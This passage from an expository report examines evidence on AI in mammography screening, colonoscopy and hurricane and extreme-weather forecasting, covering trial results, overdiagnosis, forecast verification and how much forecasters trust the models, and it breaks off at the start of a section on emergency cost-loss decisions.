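A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, because the detection rate includes harmless cancers as well as dangerous ones. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She may have surgery and radiotherapy for it and gain nothing, and her doctors cannot tell, because a harmless cancer they removed looks like a dangerous one they caught early.

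The rate of interval cancers is a better test of AI screening than the number of cancers detected. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, often because the woman has found a lump. These cancers tend to be aggressive. If AI catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings. Detecting more harmless tumours cannot lower the rate, because they would never have caused symptoms.

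In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is more than the trial can support. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. The result is still very useful to a programme that is short of radiologists, because it suggests that cutting the reading by almost half did not let many more cancers through.

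Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. But they calculate sensitivity as detected cancers divided by the total of detected and interval cancers, so every overdiagnosed cancer raises it. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may account for some of the other 65 detected cancers. Without AI, the rest would have been found at the next screening, later, or never. If most of them were cancers found earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening.

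The evidence from the types of cancer found is mixed. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive. But radiologists with AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, a dangerous type, compared with six without it. The additional cancers also included 23 in situ cancers, whose abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Only some in situ cancers become invasive. None of the additional in situ cancers in the milk ducts were of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed.

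No reader could prevent all interval cancers, because many are invisible at the time of screening. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers saw signs of cancer in only 31%. At that rate, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group would have been visible. Preventing 11 of them would be a respectable result, but even with 106,000 women, the trial was too small to confirm a reduction of that size.

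### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. It involved 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, compared with 16 radiologists and one manufacturer in MASAI. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Its "safety net" raised an alert when a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious.

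The results appear in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The table compares them with MASAI's.

| Per 1,000 women | MASAI, no AI | MASAI, AI | PRAIM, no AI | PRAIM, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 19.4 | 20.9 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| Cancers detected | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
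| In situ cancers | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.8 | 1.6 | not reported | not reported |

Overdiagnosis is a more serious worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. In situ cancers made up more than half of PRAIM's increase in detection, compared with less than a third of MASAI's, and PRAIM's increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn how the rate of interval cancers changed.

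PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists' freedom to choose which software to use biased the comparison. Some used Vara's viewer for the mammograms it had tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This moved cancers into the control group, so the researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that adjusted for who had read each mammogram and how Vara's software had tagged it. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the control group, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. Adjustment more than doubled the AI group's lead in cancers found and left it with fewer recalls than the control group. The result held up in several checks, but it depends heavily on the statistical model, and some of the researchers work for Vara.

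The safety net gives more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about mammograms they had just judged normal, and changed their minds on 1,077 of them. In those 1,077 cases, 204 women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many women had cancer in the cases where the radiologists rejected the alert.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if no radiologist had looked at the mammograms tagged as normal, reading work would have fallen by 57% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. In the AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that tag, but they typically spent 16 seconds on each, about half the time they gave to an examination without a tag. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 normal-tagged examinations, almost twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups were not comparable, so the difference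 may be due to chance or to differences between the groups. But the tag may also have made radiologists less careful, in which case the software missed more than those 20 cancers. This evidence does not justify letting the software read alone.

### Colonoscopy in the Veterans Health Administration

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, polyps in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI helps by drawing a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

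In late 2022 the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for former US soldiers, bought over 100 of these devices. According to the trial registry entry on MedPath, it could not afford them for every centre, so it chose the recipients at random. This made the rollout a more rigorous test of the devices than most hospitals run.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 facilities that got the devices with 97 that had to wait. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in the first group and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the second. Only 35,399 of the study's approximately 334,000 colonoscopies took place where a device was available, and the researchers could not see whether the doctor had used it.

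A German trial seems to contradict this. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 914 patients, whose ten doctors each had over ten years' experience. The detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without, a difference that could easily be chance. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reported that AI offers experienced doctors little help.

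The two results are compatible, because the German trial's confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.5 percentage points to a gain of 7.7, which includes the VA's gain. Lux and colleagues had planned for an increase of nine points and estimate that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients per group to confirm the small effect they saw. Even experienced doctors may benefit. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the benefit in the VA did not vary with years of experience, and that doctors who had found adenomas in over 65% of patients also improved.

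The VA's doctors could hardly have noticed the gain. They averaged about 130 colonoscopies each after the devices arrived, so a typical doctor would have found adenomas in about six more patients. In a survey of users, 40% thought the device had made no difference to their detection rate (Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Half complained of too many false alarms, although doctors did not remove more harmless tissue. A hospital that relied on its doctors' opinions to decide whether to keep the devices might have returned them.

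The benefit to patients is less certain. Patients whose doctors have higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 3% less risk for each additional percentage point in the detection rate. But that figure comes from comparing doctors, and a doctor who finds many adenomas is probably thorough in other ways. Software that mostly helps doctors find more tiny growths could raise the rate without giving the same protection against cancer.

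There is some sign of this. In the German trial, 74% of the adenomas found with AI were under six millimetres, against 61% without it. Altal and colleagues pooled five trials in less experienced doctors and found that AI raised the detection rate by 17% but did not increase the detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind. The estimate for advanced adenomas is imprecise, and Dominitz points to other research in which AI found more advanced polyps. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports an analysis of US records in which bowel cancers between examinations were nearly half as common with AI as under earlier practice, but other things may have changed over the same period.

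According to heise online, the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation on these devices, while its European counterpart gives them a weak recommendation. Based on its own detection rates and the survey, the VA decided to buy them for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

### From results to reading rules

Some programmes changed their rules before the trials reported. Region Värmland in Sweden has had one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram since 2022, when the MASAI trial was still enrolling women. The region said its biggest reason was a shortage of radiologists, according to *Region Värmland*, a page from Sectra, the company that supplied the connection. Topol writes that Hungarian clinics had used AI in screening since 2021.

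In 2021, Copenhagen's programme also began having only one person read low-risk mammograms. Lauritzen and colleagues compared the years before and after the change and found that the programme detected 17% more cancers with about a third less reading. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats such findings as evidence for AI-supported reading, though they did not come from a randomised comparison.

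Skåne, the region where MASAI took place, asked for an assessment first. In September 2024 its advisory council concluded that AI and one radiologist together could be as good as two radiologists and could free specialists for other work, but would not save money under current conditions (Region Skåne (2024)). The expert group behind the assessment, HTA syd's *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024), included Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI and so knew the evidence well but was also helping to judge her own trial.

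Lång told Lund University that "many regions in Sweden" had started using AI in screening by early 2026, and that the bar for getting started was "rather low". National guidance came more slowly, and AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, ran a preliminary study until April 2026 to help the National Board of Health and Welfare develop guidelines for such technology.

In Germany, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. The PRAIM sites could therefore add AI and save some reading time, but could not drop a reader. Eisemann and colleagues call for "urgent efforts" to include AI in the guidelines. Such a rule slows adoption, but it also keeps a programme from losing its second readers before the effect on interval cancers is known.

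None of these studies counted posts or trainees, so they cannot show whether programmes that use AI employ fewer readers, but the reduction could be large. At MASAI's rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year needs about 207,000 readings without AI and 115,000 with it. If each radiologist does 5,000 a year, the programme needs 41 readers without AI and 23 with it. It can call back the other 18 when the software fails if it has moved them to biopsies and clinics, but not if it has left their posts empty, because training a breast radiologist takes years. In MASAI, software failures left 342 mammograms without a score, and two radiologists read them in the usual way. A programme with 23 readers could read a few hundred mammograms this way, but not a month's worth. Those readers may also become less able to work without the software, a problem that researchers have begun to study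 in colonoscopy.

### Whether a trial carries over to another programme

MASAI tested one version of one program on images from one make of machine, with 16 mostly very experienced radiologists and a recall rate of about 2%. Any of these may differ elsewhere. An expert who spoke to the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2025) praised the trial but doubted that its findings would apply in Norway, where the women screened, the time between screenings and the recall rate are different. Norway is running its own trial.

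Detection also rose in PRAIM, which used different software, five makes of machine and many more radiologists, so the gain probably does not depend on anything specific to southern Sweden. But PRAIM kept both readers, so it cannot confirm that programmes elsewhere can safely use only one, which is the change that saves the most work.

The reduction in radiologists' workload may not transfer to the United States either. As Topol points out, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, so there is no second reading to remove. American clinics could reduce the workload as much only by letting the software clear some mammograms without a radiologist, which MASAI did not test.

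The same score can mean different things in different programmes and software versions. Transpara's makers had set it to give a 10 to about a tenth of mammograms, but in MASAI only 7.2% got one. If 15% of mammograms in another programme scored 10, about twice the share would need a second radiologist as in MASAI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of those that later appeared as interval cancers, about the same as before. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read most of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers.

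A programme can check some of this cheaply before changing its rules. It can run the software over a past year's mammograms, count how many get each score, and look up the scores of women who later developed interval cancers. It cannot learn from old images how its own radiologists will behave once they see the scores. It would also find it hard to measure the effect on interval cancers afterwards. A region that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 88 interval cancers, and a 20% rise would add 18, roughly as much as the number might vary by chance. The region would also have to wait two years for each year's complete count. As with small hospitals, regions that use the same software could get an answer sooner by pooling their data.

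## How weather services came to rely on AI forecasts

A hurricane forecaster who follows a bad model finds out within five days, while a screening programme that uses AI to read some of its images has to wait about two years to count the cancers it missed. The National Hurricane Center in Miami, the US government office that forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, compares its forecasts with what the storms did, a process forecasters call verification, and publishes the results every year. The Center therefore knew how to measure AI models before it had any, and it came to rely on one of them within two hurricane seasons.

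### Two ways to compute the weather

A physics-based model starts with an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at each point of a grid. For every forecast, a supercomputer has to solve the equations for how air moves and exchanges heat to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later, then repeat the calculation from each new result until it reaches the day of the forecast.

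An AI weather model starts from the same kind of estimate but does not use the equations. Its developers give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment in the past, compare its prediction for a few hours later with the actual weather, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They repeat this over decades of weather. After this training, producing a forecast takes little computing. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), an announcement from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, the laboratory's model computes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's own chips.

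Those decades of weather data come partly from physics-based models. Nobody has measured the wind over every patch of ocean, so weather centres fill the gaps by running a physics-based model over past years and continually correcting it with the available observations. Meteorologists call the result a reanalysis. Most current AI weather models learn from one, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). Dan Brown, who heads operations at the Center, likewise says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models built the baseline from which the AI models learned.

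The estimate of today's atmosphere generally comes from the same procedure. A weather service that shut down its physics-based model could therefore also make its AI forecasts worse, and cuts to weather observations threaten both kinds of forecast.

### Forecast skill

While a storm is active, the Center issues a forecast every six hours, giving the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind at intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the Center's staff use all the evidence to reconstruct each storm's actual path. They then measure the track error, which is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one.

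An average track error says little on its own, because some storms are much easier to forecast than others. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, therefore also give forecast skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

s = 100 × (e_b − e_f) ÷ e_b

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of the baseline. For tracks, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, and uses no data about the rest of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the average error 48 hours ahead was 53.4 nautical miles (about 99 kilometres) for the Center's official forecasts and 190.6 for CLIPER5. The skill was therefore 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) ÷ 190.6, or 72%. Skill is zero when the forecast is only as accurate as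 the baseline, and negative when it is less accurate.

The Center's forecasts of storm strength show why the baseline matters. Many storms in the 2025 season strengthened abruptly, and the average 48-hour error in maximum wind was 13.7 knots, up from 10.0 over the previous five years. The baseline's error rose even more, from 16.5 knots to 23.1, so skill edged up from 39% to 41%. The US government sets the Center's performance targets in terms of error rather than skill, so the Center missed its target for strength in a year when its skill was close to a record.

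The correction for difficulty is imperfect. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67% of the year-to-year variation in the Center's 24-hour track errors, but only 23% at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues consider the baseline suitable for judging a whole season but less useful for a single storm.

### From trial to blend

The Center spent 2024 and 2025 testing AI models and, in Hogsett's words, "building trust in the new tools". Google DeepMind (2025) released an experimental cyclone model to the public in June 2025. It generated 50 possible scenarios for each storm, up to 15 days ahead. Brown says the Center began using AI models in its operations in late June.

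At first, many of the AI models were still changing, and some did not produce output in time for the next official forecast. DeepMind's model was missing for the season's first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. Hogsett describes 2025 as a year of experimentation in which forecasters, as they gained experience, began to use AI models as guidance alongside their other tools. At that stage, forecasters saw an AI model's predicted track beside several others and could disregard it.

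In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which blend several models into one forecast. Some consensus aids take a simple average, while others, such as the Center's HCCA, weight each model by its past performance and try to correct its recurring errors.

Blending works because models err in different directions. If two models have typical errors of the same size and share no bias, the typical error of their average is √((1 + r) ÷ 2) times that of either model, where r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging therefore removes 29% of the error when the errors are uncorrelated, but only 5% when the correlation is 0.8. Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, which is a good reason to blend one of each. Adding a second AI model trained on the same reanalysis may help much less.

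Adding AI forecasts to the blends also made the reliance institutional, because a forecaster who distrusts DeepMind's model but starts from a consensus aid now gets some of DeepMind's forecast anyway. Agreement between DeepMind's track and the consensus is also weaker evidence than it was in 2025, when a forecaster could treat them as two separate forecasts. In 2026 the consensus may include DeepMind's forecast.

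### The 2025 results

Cangialosi and colleagues compared DeepMind's model with the official forecast using matching sets of forecasts, so that neither was judged on easier storms. They used the average of the model's scenarios as its forecast.

| Average error in 2025, by hours ahead | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official (nautical miles) | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
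| Atlantic track, DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic strength, official (knots) | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic strength, DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific strength, official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
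| Eastern Pacific strength, DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's lead over the Center in predicting storm tracks in the Atlantic was clearest in the first three days. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind predicted tracks more accurately from about two days onwards, and its error at four days was 27% smaller than the Center's. The two predicted storm strength about equally well in the Atlantic, but the Center did better at every interval in the eastern Pacific.

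Cangialosi and colleagues say DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast in the Atlantic. That is fair in terms of skill, which at 48 hours was 78% for DeepMind and 74% for the Center. But the same gap means DeepMind's average track error was 16% smaller, which matters to a town near the edge of the danger zone. Hogsett goes further and says verification shows the official forecast "surpassing any individual model forecast". That was true of the older models over several seasons, but not of DeepMind's track forecasts in 2025.

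A single season provides little evidence. The comparison included only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and these were not fully independent, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to be wrong in the same way. It is also hard to say what the official forecasts would have been without AI, because the forecasters could see DeepMind's output for most of the season and were already using it.

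In hindsight, the Center's forecasters should have relied more on DeepMind's model when predicting storm tracks. They had no reason to in the summer of 2025, because the model had no record in live use and new hurricane models usually take years to refine. That explanation is less convincing a year later. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's track errors were again smaller than the Center's, by as much as 30% at five days, even though some of the Center's own blends included DeepMind's model by then.

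### What forecasters add

Part of the gap may be deliberate. A storm's predicted landfall can move a long way from one model run to the next, and if forecasters passed on every change, officials deciding whether to evacuate would start and stop preparations every six hours. According to Local 10, the Center therefore shifts its track gradually, even though this makes the forecast somewhat less accurate.

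The Center's figures support this for older models. Between 2023 and 2025, its four- and five-day forecasts changed less from cycle to cycle than those of HCCA and the main American, British and European physics-based models. But the comparison leaves out DeepMind's model, so it doesn't show whether the Center's forecasts were also steadier than that model's.

Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, gives some evidence that they were. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error of any model for Lowell, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on an eastward shift, while the Center's moved east step by step. Franklin thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, despite its larger average error. The average includes every forecast at every lead time, so the model with the smallest error can still be less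 useful to someone who has to decide on a particular day. But Lowell is one storm, and when a sudden shift in a model's forecast is right, a forecaster who waits for confirmation gives people on the new track less warning.

The second advantage is in forecasting when storms will strengthen rapidly, which meteorologists define as a rise in maximum wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Such storms are especially dangerous because people may have prepared for a much weaker one. The Center scores these forecasts with the critical success index, which is the number of correct forecasts of rapid strengthening divided by the number of times it was forecast, observed or both. The index leaves out the many cases in which rapid strengthening was neither forecast nor observed, so a model cannot get a good score by never forecasting it.

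For storms between 2023 and 2025, the Center had a higher index than the models it used in real time, and it caught more of the cases. DeepMind's model ran in only the last of those seasons, so the comparison is mostly with earlier models. Even some of those, including blends and specialised hurricane models, had smaller strength errors than the Center for these cases in the eastern Pacific, in forecasts made about two days ahead or more.

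Forecasters also have information that the AI models lack. Brown says that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to determine a storm's current structure. That may help explain why the Center's 12-hour forecasts of strength beat DeepMind's in both oceans.

### DeepMind's extra day

DeepMind published its results in *Nature* in August 2026. It reports that the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives forecasters an extra day. DeepMind tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and describes the gain as roughly a decade of progress.

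The Center's 2025 figures can be used to test the claim on storms that occurred after the model was built. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles. The European physics-based model, the best of the older single models there over the previous three seasons, reached that error at about 49 hours, based on interpolation between the published intervals. The difference of about 23 hours supports the claim very well. But the Center's official forecast reached the same error at about 63 hours, so DeepMind's gain over what the public was already being told was only about nine hours in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, it was about 15 hours. Forecasters had already gained much of the extra day by blending older models, and perhaps by looking at DeepMind's.

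Cangialosi, Martinez, Hogsett and Franklin, who check the model, also co-wrote the paper. This probably matters less than it would in a drug trial, because the 2025 forecasts were made before the storms moved and the scoring rules are older than the model. Verification by people with no part in the work would still be better, and DeepMind has made that easier by releasing the model's code and weights.

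The model's design explains some of the gain. Forecasters have long needed two kinds of physics-based model for a cyclone, one to predict its path and one to predict its strength. A global model with a coarse grid is good at representing the large air currents that steer the storm. The storm's strength depends on what happens close to its core, and modelling that requires a fine grid over a small area. DeepMind trained a single model on both nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 past storms. Its grid squares are 28 kilometres wide, which most researchers would have considered too coarse to predict strength. DeepMind says it does not fully understand why the model works.

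The company credits the model with helping the Center forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa and its landfall in Jamaica in October 2025. Hogsett agrees that the AI models found Melissa's likely track and strength very early. But he says the older models did better on other storms, and he warns against judging a tool by one success.

The same warning applies to Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in early October 2026. Conventional models at first sent it towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model had it heading for the western Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). DeepMind's forecasts had also indicated a full week ahead that a cyclone might form. Brown thinks that AI models are good at detecting shifts in complicated steering currents. But the model predicted the storm's strength less accurately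 than the Center's blended forecast did. KJZZ reports that Isaias was Category 2 at landfall, while The Straits Times describes it as a major storm, which the Center defines as Category 3 or higher. The Center will score every forecast against the figure in its post-storm analysis.

### The European centre and NOAA

Public weather services have also built their own AI models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose global forecasts many countries use, put its AI model AIFS into operation in February 2025. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Hurricane Center's parent agency, followed with a set of global AI models that December. Both organisations kept their physics-based models running. The Hurricane Center evaluated both AI systems during the 2025 season and now uses them alongside DeepMind's.

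ECMWF's AI model shows how good performance on one task can mislead people about another. Its track forecasts in 2025 were about as good as DeepMind's and better than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. But its strength forecasts had negative skill, according to Local 10, which means that simple statistics about past storms would have been more accurate. ECMWF's physics-based model also did worse than the baseline in the Atlantic, where its average 48-hour strength error was 24.3 knots against 22.9, a skill of −6%. Lee and See's point about specificity applies here, since a forecaster has good reason to trust ECMWF's AI model on where a storm will go but very little reason to trust it on how strong the storm will be.

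AIFS underestimates the strength of cyclones partly because of how it was trained. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* explains that the model's grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a cyclone, but DeepMind's grid is about equally coarse. AIFS was also trained to minimise the average squared error of a single forecast. When the future is uncertain, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the possible futures. If a small, violent storm might be in any of ten places, the average is a broad, weak storm spread over all of them. The forecast then gives a decent estimate of the storm's position but makes it look much weaker than it will be.

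Training for longer forecasts can make this worse. Developers often finish training by feeding the model its own output for several steps and correcting the accumulated error, a method called rollout. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a version fine-tuned with rollout predicted tracks much better but greatly underestimated storm strength. A version with the same fine-tuning but no rollout kept most of the improvement in track and, beyond 36 hours, predicted strength better than ECMWF's physics-based model.

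In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a less drastic remedy, a second AI model that learns the errors AIFS usually makes in storm strength and corrects the forecast. It uses the predicted track and the surrounding wind, temperature and humidity. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the error to about a third of its previous size. For now it corrects only the single forecast. Forecasters prefer the ensemble, a large set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, which still underestimates storm strength.

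ECMWF could find this fault and test a repair within about a year because it can compare the forecast wind speed with the measured one after every storm.

### Why forecasters trust a model they cannot explain

Meteorologists can usually trace a physics-based forecast to a cause, such as an area of high pressure that steers a storm west, but they often cannot do this with an AI forecast. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that he and his colleagues feel "a little uncomfortable" when they cannot tell why a model is right. Michael Lowry, the meteorologist who wrote the Local 10 article, calls the models a black box but also says DeepMind's is the best computer model forecasters have ever had.

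Meteorologists use the models despite their discomfort. Of Lee and See's three grounds for trust, forecasters largely lack process, an understanding of how the model works, and rely instead on performance, its past accuracy. That leaves them with little to go on when a kind of weather is new to the model. Knowing why a model was right last week would help a forecaster judge whether it will be right this week. Hogsett says researchers are still working on ways to show forecasters the reasons behind an AI model's output.

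Interviews suggest that forecasters need more than a good score to trust an AI tool. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about two experimental AI tools, one for severe hail and one for storm type. They asked how a tool's technique, training, inputs, performance and developers affected its trustworthiness, and found that forecasters decide whether to trust a tool over time rather than when they first see it. The study took place before DeepMind's model entered service and did not cover hurricanes, but its finding fits the Center's decision to let forecasters watch the models for a season before building one into its blends.

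The Center also shows the public how uncertain its forecasts are, using the forecast cone on its maps. It sizes the cone so that two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years would have fallen inside. For 2026, most of the circles that make up the cone shrank, by up to 8%. If AI continues to reduce errors, the cone will keep shrinking, with a lag, and the public will see the improvement without having to know where it came from. But the cone is only a good guide if next year's errors resemble those of the past five years, and an AI model might fail in a way not seen in its short record.

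### Weather without precedent

Such a failure is most likely in weather more extreme than anything in the training data. An AI model trained on past weather might do well on almost every day but badly on the few days when a forecast matters most.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this on weather over land. For each square of a global grid and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in a reanalysis of 1979 to 2017, the years on which developers had trained most of the AI models. They looked for weather in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond those limits. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring squares, so each record is not a separate disaster.

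Researchers compared three AI models, DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model Fuxi, with ECMWF's main physics-based model. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller errors than the physics-based model for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller errors for wind. For record-breaking weather, the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days, when people are making their final preparations.

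The AI models tended to forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and they predicted too few records overall. These errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in a physics-based model impose no such cap. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so blending only AI models would give little protection.

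This weakness barely affects an average score because records are so rare. The study covered about 244,000 squares of land twice a day for a year, or about 179 million values, and roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record. A model could do very badly on all of those records and still have the lowest average error. A weather service that chose its models by average error could therefore choose one that does poorly on the most dangerous days.

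Testing forecasts only on days when a record was broken can be unfair, because it rewards a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked cases where the operational version of GraphCast and the physics-based model had both predicted a record, and counted false alarms as well as misses. The physics-based model still did better. The result was the same in 2018, a year with a different pattern of Pacific temperatures. They left out rainfall because the reanalysis is unreliable for it. GraphCast did predict at least one unprecedented rainfall well, in Dubai in 2024, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

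The main objection to the study is that it tested older models. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who had no part in the study, calls them an "older generation" in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. All three give a single forecast, and single-forecast models trained on squared error blur extremes, as ECMWF's model does with cyclones. Newer models, including DeepMind's cyclone model, generate many scenarios, some of which can be far more extreme than the average. In 2026, DeepMind raised its number of scenarios from 50 to 1,000, partly to capture rare events such as a cyclone suddenly strengthening.

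More scenarios would fix the blurring, but they may not remove the ceiling. Zhang and colleagues expect the newer models to have similar trouble because those models learn from the same reanalysis. Melissa does not settle the question. It was exceptional for Jamaica, but the worldwide archive contains other cyclones as strong, so the model did not have to forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. A heatwave hotter than any on record would be a harder test. Developers could also fill gaps in the training data with extreme weather simulated by physics-based models. One AI model, FourCastNet, became much better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included the strongest ones.

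The researchers are now running the same test on newer models that produce many scenarios, according to Physics World, although some of the latest are not public. DeepMind made one of the most important, its cyclone model, public in August. Until the new tests produce results, forecasters have good reason to give a physics-based model more weight when it predicts record heat and an AI model predicts something milder, even if the AI has been more accurate all year. Fischer told Tandon that the study was a "warning shot" against replacing the older models too quickly, and he and his colleagues recommend that weather services pay to run both kinds side by side.

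## How emergency agencies act on AI warnings and damage estimates

Even with a very good hurricane forecast, county officials face a hard choice, because they have to order any evacuation while the storm will still probably miss them. Agencies that deal with floods, fires and earthquakes face similar choices. These agencies adopted AI fairly late. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, found only a few machine-learning models in routine use for natural hazards, according to FedScoop's *AI algorithms could be used to better forecast natural disasters*.

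### When a warning justifies action

Forecasters often analyse the choice with the cost-loss rule. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of the event. An agency that does nothing loses pL on average, while one that acts pays C whatever happens. It should therefore act when

p > C ÷ L

NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* sets out the rule and assumes, for simplicity, that acting prevents the whole loss.

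Suppose evacuating a riverside district costs $1 million (C) and would avoid $10 million in losses (L) if a flood came, counting deaths and injuries as best the agency can. C ÷ L is then 10%, so the agency should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%.

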